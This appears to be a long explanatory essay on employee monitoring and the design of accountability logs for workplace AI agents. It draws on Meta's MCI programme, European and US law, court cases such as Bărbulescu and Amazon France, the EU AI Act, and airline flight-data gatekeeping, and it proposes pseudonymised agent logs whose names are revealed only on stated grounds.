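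The software ran on company devices used by full-time and contingent workers. A pop-up asked them to enable it, but when an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that "there is no option to opt out of this on your work provided laptop", according to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*. Meta was also about to lay off 10% of its workforce, and some employees feared that they were training their own replacements.

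In May, CNA's *Meta tool to track employee mouse clicks on collision course*, another Reuters report, reported that the software drew on more than 200 apps and websites. An employee had used Claude to help analyse its log files and concluded that it also collected web addresses, copied text, code changes and when computers went to sleep and woke up. Meta called the conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but wouldn't answer questions about the details. The employee's post about the analysis later disappeared from Meta's internal site, and the company didn't say whether it had removed the post.

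Meta changed the programme in June after more than 1,500 employees signed a petition against it. The change let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. A pause helps someone who needs to open a bank statement, but it is a poor substitute for withdrawing consent, because the recording starts again half an hour later and Meta keeps what it has already recorded.

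On 18 June Meta discovered that staff across the company could open the MCI data. Outlook Business' *Meta Halts Employee Tracking Initiative MCI Amid Privacy Breach* reports that engineers installed a fix within four hours, but it didn't work. Another engineer reported the exposure on 22 June, and Meta suspended the programme that day. IBTimes UK's *Meta CTO Says He'd Like to Sue Leakers* reports that the exposed data included private conversations and performance records, spread over roughly 45,000 database tables. Meta said it had no sign that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

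The programme was still suspended in mid-September, and Meta said participation would be optional if it returned. By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data*, 2026). It is unclear what Meta gained. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* reports that a manager said in July that the data had not gone into the latest models, and that Bosworth said it had been more useful than expected. Both could be true if Meta had used the data only for tests.

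One campaigner called the outcome "a historic win" for the employees. Their petition probably won them the pause button and the exemptions, but the suspension followed a security failure. The employees were well paid, with a median salary of $388,200 in 2025, yet none of them could get out of the programme in April by asking Bosworth, and they got concessions only after many of them had asked together.

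Employees also could not check everything Meta promised about the purpose of its data collection. In July, a group of 26 current and former employees sued the company, alleging that it had used activity-monitoring data, among other things, to help decide whom to lay off. That data may not have come from MCI, which was only a month old when the layoffs began, but an employee who had relied on Meta's promise would have had no easy way to find out.

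### The position of Meta's European staff

Meta didn't install MCI on its European employees' computers. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor who co-wrote the essay on bargaining, told Reuters that European law would probably prohibit it. He noted that German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime.

In the leading German case, from 2017, a company told its staff that it would log their use of its systems, then recorded a web developer's every keystroke and took regular screenshots. The developer didn't object. The Federal Labour Court held that silence after a notice isn't consent, refused to consider the recordings, and found the developer's dismissal invalid.

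IBTimes UK probably gives consent too much importance when it attributes the European exemption to Meta's inability to get explicit consent from every worker. Even if every European employee had signed, regulators would have doubted that they had signed freely, and Meta would still have had to show that it needed so much data.

Meta told European staff that the software would also capture their emails and messages with American colleagues who had MCI. It told the Irish regulator that European employees' data didn't fall within the tool's "primary purpose". Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB told Reuters that even limited or indirect capture could break the GDPR, partly because people had written those messages for work and not to train AI.

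The claims office could easily make the same mistake. If agent 7 reads an email from the plumber, the log may store the plumber's words, even though nobody at the plumbing firm has seen the office's notice.

Meta also said it couldn't look up or delete any one person's data because it had separated the MCI data from employees' identities. The snapshots and messages could still reveal who someone was, and that person couldn't have them removed. An agent log for accountability needs nearly the opposite design, with entries that can be found by a person's name but contain very little.

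### Notice laws in the United States

Meta could refuse to let workers opt out because American law mostly requires no more than notice. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that federal law sets no limit on worker surveillance, and that state laws at most require employers to tell workers about it in general terms.

TechTarget lists California, Connecticut and Delaware as states that require written notice of electronic monitoring. Connecticut employers must also post the notice where staff can see it. Delaware employers can either give notice each day the employee uses the system or give it once and have the employee acknowledge it. A similar New York law, in force since 2022, requires new staff to acknowledge the notice and sets fines of $500 for a first offence, rising to $3,000 for a third.

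An employee who signs an acknowledgement confirms only that they have read it, even though it looks like a consent form. If Arkwright worked in New York and refused to sign, the insurer could still monitor Arkwright.

California is a partial exception to Ajunwa's summary. Its general privacy law has fully covered employees of larger companies since 2023. They can ask for copies of their data and, with many exceptions, ask for it to be deleted. The federal National Labor Relations Act also gives some protection to workers who organise against monitoring, and the flyers for the petition at Meta cited it.

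Notice laws have some value because workers who know about a log can complain about it together, as Meta's did, or at least avoid opening their medical results at work. But an employer can give accurate notice of a bad system. For example, an insurer would comply with New York's notice law if it told its staff there that it would rank them by approval time every week.

### An experiment with consultation in three German firms

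An employer might worry that consulting workers will make a system less productive. Milanez tested this in three German manufacturing firms for a 2025 OECD working paper, *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*. Algorithmic management means using software for part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks or judging performance.

Workers took part in a laboratory experiment with a simulation of such a system. The simulation had adjustable features that affected both productivity and job quality. In consultations, workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that they believed would keep the firm's productivity gains and improve the workers' jobs.

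Aloisi and De Stefano summarise this as showing that consultation preserved productivity and improved job quality. This slightly overstates the result, because the experiment tested a simulation and the result depends on participants' judgements, not on months of real production. Milanez calls for further studies with more participants, sectors and countries.

The German setting may also matter, because managers there know that a works council can block a monitoring system and so have a reason to listen. The experiment can't show whether managers would compromise as readily with workers who could only offer opinions.

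Other, weaker evidence also supports consultation. *The impact of AI on the workplace*, which presents OECD surveys from seven countries, links consultation with better outcomes for workers, although good employers may simply consult more. heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* reports a Weizenbaum Institute study in which employees' acceptance of AI often depended on whether the works council was involved.

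The claims office could easily copy this method. Before switching on its log, it could fill a test version with invented entries and let reviewers, managers and representatives try different settings. If Arkwright accepted an entry with a name and a time but objected to the count of seconds, the group could try the log without the count. They are likely to make more progress discussing a real screen than a policy document.

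### Questions to settle before the logging starts

Someone in Arkwright's position should have written answers to these questions before an agent makes its first entry under their name:

1. What will an entry about me look like? A sample is better than a description, and it should include any fields that the supplier turns on by default.
2. What will the office use the log for, and which uses has it ruled out? "Improving our service" is too vague, because it could include a ranking.
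3. What is the legal basis? If the answer is consent, what happens to me if I refuse, and who will know that I did?
4. Who can search the log by my name, and does anyone have to approve the search?
5. When does the office delete my entries, and what happens to copies and monthly totals?
6. How can I see an entry about me and add an explanation, for example that I already had the file open when I approved a payment in 11 seconds?
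7. Does the log capture messages from customers or colleagues who haven't been told about it?
8. Who negotiated these terms for the staff, and could they have said no?
9. If an update adds a new field, will the office ask again before using it?
10. Who is the accountable owner of the log itself, and can that person switch it off?

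## Limits on what monitoring data may be used for

Once the claims office has told its 40 employees what the agent log is for, three principles in the EU's GDPR restrict what else the office can do with the entries. An employer can follow one of these principles and still break another.

Under purpose limitation, an employer that collects data for one stated purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. If the employer has notified staff that the log is for tracing mistakes and security breaches, an investigator can search it for whoever approved a misdirected payment. Using the same log to choose the employee of the month would need a separate justification.

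Data minimisation means holding only the data that the purpose requires. It applies field by field, so the office can justify recording the approver's name more easily than the number of seconds before approval. It also affects how long the office may keep each field.

The proportionality test compares what the employer gains with what workers lose. Monitoring fails if it wouldn't achieve its aim, if something less intrusive would work as well, or if the aim is too minor to justify the intrusion. Employers mostly face this test when they rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis.

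A weakness of purpose limitation is that the employer writes the purpose. An employer that announced "security and individual performance reviews" on the first day would have no change of purpose to explain later, and only the other two principles would restrict it. But the stated purpose can't be vague. In 2013 the Article 29 Working Party included "IT-security purposes" in its examples of purposes that are usually too vague without more detail.

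### A request from the personnel department

Suppose that in December the personnel department asks for each reviewer's number of approvals and average approval time to use in annual performance reviews. The figures would come from the agent security log, and the notice to staff never mentioned this use. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five things to consider when deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one.

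One factor is the link between the purpose the data was collected for and its proposed new use. The head of claims could cite the security risk of careless approvals as a reason to recheck some of them, but not as a reason to use average approval times, which don't show whether anyone was careless.

The context also matters, especially Arkwright's relationship with the insurer. Arkwright had to use the approval screen to do the job, was told it was there to catch mistakes, and depends on the insurer for a salary. Few people in that position would expect their employer to use data from the screen in their appraisal.

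The nature of the data is the factor most favourable to the office, since a list of payment approvals is much less sensitive than a medical file. But regular gaps in the log could still reveal prayer times or a course of hospital treatment, and the European Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if it reveals such things indirectly.

Arkwright could receive a smaller bonus or be put on a redundancy list, possibly because of an 11-second approval that was sensible. Safeguards such as pseudonyms don't help much here, because a performance review has to identify the person being reviewed.

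Four of the five factors to be weighed count against the request, so the office should refuse it, although a court might disagree about one factor. The International Labour Organization's 1997 code of practice on workers' personal data, which isn't binding, also supports refusal, and it doesn't depend on weighing factors. It advises against using data from computer security measures to control workers' behaviour.

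The personnel department can still have some figures. The GDPR treats statistics as a compatible purpose, subject to safeguards, as long as nobody uses them to make decisions about a particular person. The office could therefore publish the average wait for an approval across all 6,000 cases in a month.

The employer could also announce a new purpose and start collecting data for it in January. The new notice wouldn't allow it to use last year's entries for that purpose, and the new collection would need its own legal basis and have to be proportionate. The German insurer that wanted continuous statistics on its claims handlers failed on proportionality even though it had been open about the purpose.

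If the office used the old log anyway, Arkwright's best chance of finding out would be to request a copy of the data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article of November 2026, describes how Uber drivers used this right to get information about the company's pricing and ratings. A Dutch appeal court ordered Uber to disclose that information in 2023. The European Parliament is now considering changes to the GDPR that could let an employer refuse a request if the worker wants the data for something other than data protection, such as an employment dispute. A study for the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the changes would make similar cases harder to win. The institute is on the union side, but its reasoning is plausible because workers can seldom prove misuse of data that only the employer holds.

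### Function creep at Microsoft and in hospitals

Such a clear request from an employer is less common than function creep, the gradual use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the original one.

In November 2020 Microsoft released Productivity Score, a feature of its Microsoft 365 office software. Email and chat services have to record who sent what and when in order to work. Productivity Score used such records to advise companies on how well they were using the software. It also let managers look up an employee by name and see, for instance, on how many of the past 28 days that person had sent email or posted in a chat.

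Wolfie Christl, a privacy researcher in Vienna, publicised this, and many people objected. Microsoft had already insisted that the feature was not a tool for monitoring work. On 1 December, about a week after Christl's criticism, it announced that it would remove user names and show those measures only for the organisation as a whole. It later renamed the feature Adoption Score, which better describes what it was meant to measure.

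Critics objected to what managers could do with the screen, not to a known case of a manager punishing someone. Microsoft quickly removed the names, which suggests they weren't essential, since it could still give its advice without them. In 2021 the company began hiding names by default in its other usage reports too, although a customer's administrators can switch them back on.

The study of emergency physicians' overtime was small and had their consent, but the access logs that hospitals keep to protect patients have also been used to measure doctors' work on a much larger scale. *Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt et al., 2017) used three years of log data on 142 family doctors in Wisconsin and found that they spent 5.9 hours of an 11.4-hour working day in the records system, including 1.4 hours outside clinic hours. Researchers in San Francisco later used such logs to estimate how long trainee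 doctors worked.

Epic, the largest supplier of these systems in the US, now gives its customers a tool called Signal that shows how much time each clinician spends on tasks in the software. One of its measures, popularly known as "pajama time", is how much work doctors do in the evening.

Each step had a good reason. The Wisconsin study gave doctors evidence that the software was taking up much of their day, and a clinic can use the evening figures to find out who needs help. But a dashboard that grew out of a safeguard for patients now shows managers data about named doctors. The federal health privacy law doesn't prevent this, because it protects information about patients, not about the people who treat them.

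A hospital has to know which doctor opened a patient's file, and the claims office has to know who approved a payment. Neither can delete the column of names, as Microsoft could to fix its problem. Both have to control how the names are used, partly by technical means.

### Mr Bărbulescu's messages

The European Convention on Human Rights also limits monitoring, and it applies in more countries than EU law does. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), from the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights.

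Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week, and when he denied any private use, it produced 45 pages of transcripts. They included messages to his brother and his fiancée, some about his health and sex life. The company dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

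By 11 votes to 6, the Grand Chamber found that Romania had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. It held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". It then set out what national courts should examine:

- whether the employer told the employee about the monitoring beforehand, and clearly described its nature
- how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered only the flow of messages or also their content, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results
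- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier if it reads the content
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the employee, and whether the employer used the results for its declared aim
- whether there were adequate safeguards, especially against reading content without prior warning

The employee must also be able to bring the matter before a court.

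The Romanian courts hadn't established whether Bărbulescu knew that his employer might read his messages, or why it needed to read them. Romania had to pay him €1,365 in costs and nothing for his distress, so the case matters more for its list of factors for judging workplace monitoring than for the award.

A log of approvals resembles a record of the flow of messages, and monitoring flow is easier to justify than monitoring content. But an office that also stores everything people type to an agent is storing content. If Pike asks agent 7 to help word a letter to a doctor, the log will contain Pike's medical information, and the insurer would need a very good reason to read it. The factor about declared aims has much the same effect as purpose limitation. An employer that tells staff a log is for security and then uses it to decide bonuses would struggle to justify that under either.

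### Amazon's warehouse scanners

On 27 December 2023, the French data protection regulator, CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, mainly for excessive monitoring of its workers. The company runs Amazon's large warehouses in France. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that the workers carry scanners that document their tasks in real time. The scanners fed 43 quality indicators, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, and the legal dispute concentrated on three of them.

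| Indicator | What set it off | CNIL, 2023 | Council of State, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | Less than 1.25 seconds between two scans while putting items into storage | Unlawful | Lawful |
| "Idle time" | No scan for ten minutes or more | Unlawful | Lawful |
| "Latency" | A gap of one to ten minutes, around breaks or the start or end of a shift | Unlawful | Lawful |

Amazon gave reasons for all three indicators. It argued that someone who scans two items within a second may have put one in the wrong place, and that idle time usually meant a technical fault, a worker who needed help, or too many unauthorised breaks. CNIL accepted that quality and safety were legitimate aims. But, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Watching the clock* recounts, it noted that Amazon already had plenty of other real-time indicators for them, and it judged these three excessive.

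Amazon appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court. On 23 December 2025 the court cut the fine to €15 million and ruled that all three indicators were lawful. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*, the court found that the "stow machine gun" indicator was meant to catch errors and didn't force anyone to work at a particular speed. It also found that the idle-time indicator ignored short pauses and that the latency indicator covered only a few moments of the day.

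Amazon still lost on data minimisation. It had kept every indicator for 31 days and couldn't show that it needed each one for that long to plan work, advise people or evaluate them. The court called this "serious negligence". Amazon also hadn't contested several smaller breaches, such as failing to inform temporary workers properly.

The ruling makes it harder to argue that the GDPR forbids all timing of individual workers. In February 2023 a court in Hanover had also overruled a regulator and let Amazon record output minute by minute at a German warehouse. Both courts were more lenient than the regulators, and both decisions are hard to reconcile with the German ruling on claims handlers.

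For the claims office, the closest equivalent to the "stow machine gun" would be a warning whenever someone approves a payment in under two seconds, which is too little time to read even the amount. The warning would be meant to catch mistakes and would not appear for most approvals, including Arkwright's 11-second one. The French reasoning gives much less support to a table of everyone's average times. The office would have to delete even the warnings once someone had rechecked the payments, unless it could explain why it still needed them.

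An idle-time indicator would be unreliable in an office, where people do much of their work away from the keyboard. In December 2024 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 over software that counted time without keyboard or mouse activity as idle and also took screenshots. CNIL pointed out that meetings and phone calls are work.

### Which workplace agents are high-risk

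The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on what an AI system is for. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its rules on high-risk uses, including those in employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which in employment include recruitment, promotion or dismissal decisions, assigning tasks based on someone's behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. These systems can affect a person's livelihood, and a worker who gets a bad score may not know how the system produced it. An agent that pays for burst pipes can also do harm, but it doesn't evaluate the people who work with it.

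| System in or near the claims office | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 7, which pays water-damage claims | No | Annex III doesn't list property insurance, and the agent doesn't evaluate staff |
| An agent that prices life insurance for individual customers | Yes | Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| An AI system sold to score reviewers | Yes | It evaluates workers' performance |
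| An AI system that sends hard claims to the reviewers with the best records | Yes | It allocates tasks according to individual behaviour |
| A spreadsheet that sorts approvals by reviewer | No | It isn't an AI system, although the GDPR still applies |

The spreadsheet could do nearly as much damage as the scoring system. Aloisi and De Stefano criticise the Act for leaving out management software that doesn't meet its definition of AI.

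Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on the purpose stated in the instructions and advertising of its provider, usually the company that built it. A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as putting log entries in a standard format. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, which under the GDPR includes automated analysis of someone's performance at work.

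A deployer can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk system. Suppose the head of claims gives a general-purpose agent the November log and asks it to rank the reviewers for their appraisals. If this changes the agent's intended purpose, the insurer counts as the provider under the Act and would have to manage the system's risks, document how it works and assess its compliance. A monthly report would probably amount to a new purpose, though a single question might not.

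An insurer that bought a scoring system for this purpose would have the lighter duties of a deployer. It would have to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee the system, which would itself score the reviewers who supervise agent 7. It would have to keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. It would also have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the system.

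The six-month minimum can be reconciled with Amazon's trouble over 31 days. It applies to logs of how a high-risk system operated, which are kept so that someone can check its scores. It doesn't permit keeping every measurement of every worker, and the exception for data protection law leaves room for a shorter period.

In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Pape (2026) notes that the EU AI Act places lighter obligations on deployers than on providers, and that the GDPR does not specify when employers may monitor staff. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers about a scoring system but not to get their agreement. Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, which gives employers some incentive to buy early. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions,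 except for medical or safety reasons.

### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act that could fill some of these gaps. Roxana Mînzatu, the vice-president responsible, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December 2026. It was still unpublished on 1 December, according to EFBWW, a federation of construction unions, so there is no legal text on algorithmic management yet, only a description of what the Commission has in mind.

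According to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), that part of the law aims to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. The document doesn't define "excessive". According to Angene's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026), the Commission hadn't confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several laws.

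In December 2025 the European Parliament asked for a directive on algorithmic management, with rules on transparency, human oversight and consultation. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a set of policy options, would ban monitoring for certain purposes and in certain contexts. It would allow algorithmic management only on a restricted set of legal bases and after a proportionality assessment. The bans would help with the weakness in purpose limitation, because employers could not monitor for a banned purpose even if they had clearly announced it. The employers' federation BusinessEurope warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness, while the European Trade Union Confederation wants binding rules that keep humans in control.

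The EU already has similar bans for people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. The Platform Work Directive forbids platforms to monitor workers' private conversations, track them off duty or predict whether they will join a union. But two years after its adoption and days before the 2 December 2026 deadline, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had put it into national law, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). If the Quality Jobs Act turns out to be a directive, office workers may wait at least as long for such bans, because Parliament and the member states must first agree on it.

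### New South Wales and California

New South Wales treats monitoring as a health and safety matter. In 2026 the Australian state amended its work safety law to cover "digital work systems", which include algorithms, AI and online platforms. Businesses have to make sure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that these systems don't put workers' health and safety at risk. They have to consider risks such as unreasonable workloads, unreasonable performance metrics and excessive monitoring. Union officials with an entry permit can ask to inspect a system if they suspect a breach.

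This covers harms that the GDPR can miss. For example, an insurer might collect approval times lawfully and then set a target that makes its reviewers ill. But the state's law restricts reuse much less than the GDPR does. Its Workplace Surveillance Act of 2005 lets an employer use records from open surveillance for any legitimate purpose related to employment or to its business, which would almost certainly include an annual review.

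California is closer to Europe on this point. Its privacy law requires larger companies to use personal data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose they collected it for, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. A Californian insurer with a security log would face some of the same questions about using it in annual reviews. Britain's version of the GDPR also includes purpose limitation. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation that closed on 30 September, asked about further rules on workplace monitoring, but these are not yet government policy.

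### When an inquiry needs names

A security manager could fairly object that these limits might protect a thief. If a reviewer is approving payments to a cousin, the insurer has to find out which reviewer. Nobody can know in advance which entries will matter, so the office has to record names in all of them. Each payment may look normal on its own, so the investigator may need six months of one person's approvals, and perhaps some of their colleagues' for comparison.

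All of this is right, and the law largely allows for it. Tracing a suspected fraud is one of the purposes of a security log, so an investigator who uses the log for that isn't putting the data to a new use. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted secret monitoring in a serious case. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket had found unexplained losses for five months, reaching more than €24,000 in the worst month. It hid cameras above the checkouts for ten days, and they showed employees stealing. The Grand Chamber applied the *Bărbulescu* factors and found no violation, by 14 votes to 3, even though the staff had not been warned about the hidden cameras. It added that the slightest suspicion of theft would not be enough to justify secret monitoring.

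German law similarly lets an employer use staff data to uncover a crime only if documented facts give reason to suspect the person concerned. The investigator of the cousin's payments can meet this condition by starting with the bank account that received the money and then looking at whoever approved the transfers. Starting with all 40 employees and looking for anyone who seems odd would be much harder to defend. If the insurer used an AI system to do this by scoring each person's behaviour, the system would probably be high-risk as well.

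In December 2025 the French Council of State held that employees involved in an internal inquiry can see the personal data about them that the employer used, according to the union FGTA-FO's legal digest, *Veille juridique du 4 au 17 decembre 2025* (2025). They can't demand the inquiry report, and the employer can refuse a request that is clearly unfounded or excessive. With the data, someone like Arkwright could point out that a colleague was using the account that day.

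The harder disagreement is about how an inquiry's findings may be used afterwards. If an inquiry establishes that Arkwright approved dozens of payments without opening them, it would be absurd for the head of claims to praise Arkwright's diligence in the annual review a month later. The insurer can take the finding into account because it came from a specific suspicion and Arkwright had a chance to answer it. That doesn't entitle the head of claims to search the other 39 employees' entries for similar conduct before their reviews.

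## Designing records that identify a person only when needed

The most reliable way to stop the head of claims from searching the other 39 employees' entries is to keep names out of the log that the head of claims can open. The office still needs a record of the names, or nobody could ask Arkwright about the misdirected £1,840. It can therefore keep a log of everything the agents do, with a code in place of each employee's name, and a separate key that shows which code belongs to whom. Someone outside the claims department looks after the key. Airlines have handled data about their pilots in much the same way for years.

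### A full log of what the agents do

The log should record nearly everything about the agents. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between a log that mentions an action and one with enough detail to reconstruct it. If an entry shows that an agent queried a database, but not what it asked for or what came back, an investigator can't do much with it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points to a similar gap in AIMS, a draft internet standard, whose seven minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. An office that kept only those fields would know that agent 7 had made a payment, but not that the money went to the wrong customer.

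A log can also miss actions. In *Tracing the Messy Middle*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a recorder for coding agents for 93 days. The agents' session files contained 6,775 requests to language models, but the gateway, which logs requests on their way to the model, captured only 91. The rest ran under subscriptions that bypassed it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends testing a log's completeness against a record that the agent doesn't write. The office's bank statement is already such a record for payments.

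### Codes instead of names

With codes, the minimum entry that traces the £1,840 looks like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Paid £1,840 on claim 55213, with the recipient's account and the payment reference |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 18:47 |
| Agent | Claims-agent-7, run 0412 |
| Authority | Delegated by N4KX; permission to create payments |
| Approval | T9QM, in person, on approval screen version 14 |

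In the key, N4KX is Pike and T9QM is Arkwright. The head of claims stays in the register of owners under their own name.

The schema that Hou and colleagues propose identifies a developer by a hash, which is a scrambled version of a name or number. A plain hash of a given name is always the same, so anyone with the staff list could hash all 40 names and look for a match, which wouldn't work with random codes.

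With a permanent random code, a manager could still count T9QM's 150 approvals, and once a single inquiry revealed that T9QM was Arkwright, all 150 would be linked to Arkwright. Using a new code for every entry prevents both problems, but then nobody reading the log can see that one person approved six payments to the same account. Software under the key holder's control would have to look for such patterns.

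Requests and claim files can also reveal names. Pike might sign a request to the agent, or the claim file might show "approved by T. Arkwright" to everyone in the department. The office should store the text of requests separately and hide the approver's name in the claim file too. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each role its own view of the record. Developers would see an agent's detailed steps and errors, while auditors would see the policy version, permissions and overrides. Most of that work doesn't require an employee's name.

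### Who holds the key, and when it opens

The key holder shouldn't be the head of claims or anyone else who decides the reviewers' pay, shifts or appraisals. A large insurer could use its internal audit department, and a small one could pay an outside firm. If a staff representative holds a second password, neither the representative nor the key holder can unlock the key alone.

They need written grounds for revealing a name, agreed before the first request arrives. These could be:

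- a customer, auditor or regulator has questioned a particular action, and the coded record can't answer the question
- documented facts point to fraud or deliberate misuse
- harm is continuing, and someone has to reach the employee to stop it
- the employee has asked to see their own entries

A request should specify the entry sought and the grounds for seeking it. A request for "everything T. Arkwright did in November" would fail unless a fraud inquiry had already narrowed its focus to Arkwright.

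Every request, including refused ones, goes on a list with the requester, the ground and the decision. Employees can see requests that concern them. *Rethinking People Analytics With Inverse Transparency by Design* (2023) calls this principle inverse transparency, because the people in the data can watch those who use it. Participants in a three-month study unanimously thought it would improve the workplace. The study only modelled a workplace, so it can't show how managers would behave when deciding real bonuses.

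*Decentralized Inverse Transparency With Blockchain* (2023) objects that such a list still requires trust in the employer and its system administrators, who might alter it. It proposes spreading the list over many computers, which seems excessive for an office of 40. A simpler method adds a short fingerprint to each item, calculated from that item and the one before it, so changing an old item changes every later fingerprint. If the staff representative receives the latest fingerprint each night, nobody can rewrite the list without creating a mismatch. This doesn't detect a search that was never recorded, so people should be able to open the key only through the software that writes the list.

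Each row of the key needs a deletion date. The office might delete the names behind routine lookups after three months and keep those behind payments for as long as a customer can reasonably complain. It would suspend deletion for entries covered by an open inquiry. The agent's action can stay in the log after the name is deleted. Backups of the key need the same deletion dates, or the names will still be recoverable from an old copy.

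### How airlines protect pilots' identities

Airliners record many measurements on every flight. In flight data monitoring, software searches these recordings for events such as hard landings and rushed approaches. The data might not include the pilots' names, but anyone with the roster could work out who was flying.

*Preparing a Memorandum of Understanding for an FDM Programme* (2015), from the European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum, explains that EU law requires airlines to monitor flight data from aeroplanes over 27 tonnes without punishing people, and with safeguards for the source of the data. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) calls for a written procedure to protect identities, signed by management and the pilots' representatives, in *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*. Inspectors using Oman CAA's *Flight Data Monitoring Programme (FDMP FOQA) Manual Compliance Checklist*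 (2026) check for a similar agreement.

The gatekeeper is usually someone from the pilots' association. According to the UK CAA's *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, only the gatekeeper may connect an event with an identity. If analysts want to know why a hard landing happened, the gatekeeper contacts the pilot and passes on the explanation without the pilot's name. The airline may learn that the crew met a sudden gust, which the recording alone might not have made clear.

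The *Template Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2023) from IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, also lets a pilot decline the interview without punishment and keeps everything off the pilot's personal file. The gatekeeper can't be a manager who supervises pilots. The European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum rules out using the data for ranking, performance evaluation or career progression. It suggests removing identities after six months and keeping the remaining data for five years. It also allows a permanent number for each pilot, so analysts can notice repeated problems before anyone knows whose they are.

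### When protection ends

The protection has limits. The UK CAA's *CAP 739* (2013) calls it "irresponsible" to guarantee total confidentiality when there is a significant continuing risk to safety. Under its sample agreement, if one pilot has repeated events or a single event seriously endangers an aircraft, the airline asks the pilots' association to withdraw anonymity, which the association will "normally consider". The IFALPA template requires a unanimous decision by a group that includes the association's representatives, which in effect gives the association a veto. Data from an accident may fall outside these agreements.

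US federal regulations in the eCFR also restrict the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration receives summary statistics and can't use data from an approved programme to penalise an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

The principle behind these limits is called "just culture". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines it as a culture that doesn't punish front-line staff for conduct that is reasonable for someone with their training and experience. It doesn't protect gross negligence, deliberate rule-breaking or destructive acts. For example, a pilot keeps the protection after misjudging a crosswind but loses it by descending below a safe height to show a friend the view.

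The hard cases are between these. CAP 739 describes grossly negligent crews as failing to use "such care, skill or foresight as a reasonable man in his situation would exercise". That is close to the usual test for ordinary carelessness, so an airline that applied it literally could identify a pilot for many honest mistakes. A better test is whether the person knew they were taking a serious risk and took it anyway. In the claims office, Arkwright made an honest error by approving the £1,840 on a screen that didn't show an address. If Arkwright had seen a warning that the recipient's name didn't match and clicked through it to finish early, that would have been reckless. Approving a cousin's invented claim would have been a wilful violation.

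### What happened at Shanghai Airlines

*Fairly Disciplined* (Rosenkrans, 2009) illustrates why airlines accept these limits. From 2000 to 2004, Shanghai Airlines punished pilots for events in their flight data and named them in notices to their colleagues. Pilots said as little as possible when asked what had happened. Captains stopped letting first officers fly, because they would also be punished for a first officer's mistake.

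The airline tried a new policy in 2005 and adopted it fully the next year. It used a minor event only to track trends if the crew reported it within 48 hours, the data confirmed their report, and they'd had no related event in the past 12 months. Crews who made somewhat harder landings received counselling, but their managers didn't learn their names. The worst cases still led to suspension, retraining and a notice naming the crew.

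Crews had filed 4 reports in 2004. They filed 262 in 2005, 540 in 2006 and 716 in 2007, while the rate of actual events did not rise, according to Fan Hai-xiang, who led the change. From 2005 to 2007 the airline issued 77 notices and named the crew in nine of them.

These figures come from the airline itself and have no comparison group. Pilots also had a new reason to report anything doubtful, because a report protected them from punishment, and most reports were about things they only suspected. Even so, an airline can't act on a suspected hard landing unless someone reports it.

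Some managers disliked the change. One, who was responsible for two fleets of Boeing 737s, asked Fan who had made a mistake and said that if it came from another manager's fleet, he wouldn't change anything in his own. Fan refused to tell him and asked him to fix the problem in his fleet. The head of claims could react to a bad approval in the same way, by talking to Arkwright without changing the screen.

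### Where the comparison with an office fails

An insurer has more need to identify people than an airline does, because a reviewer can profit from a false payment while a pilot gains nothing from a hard landing. It would therefore be hard to defend giving a staff representative a veto over a fraud inquiry.

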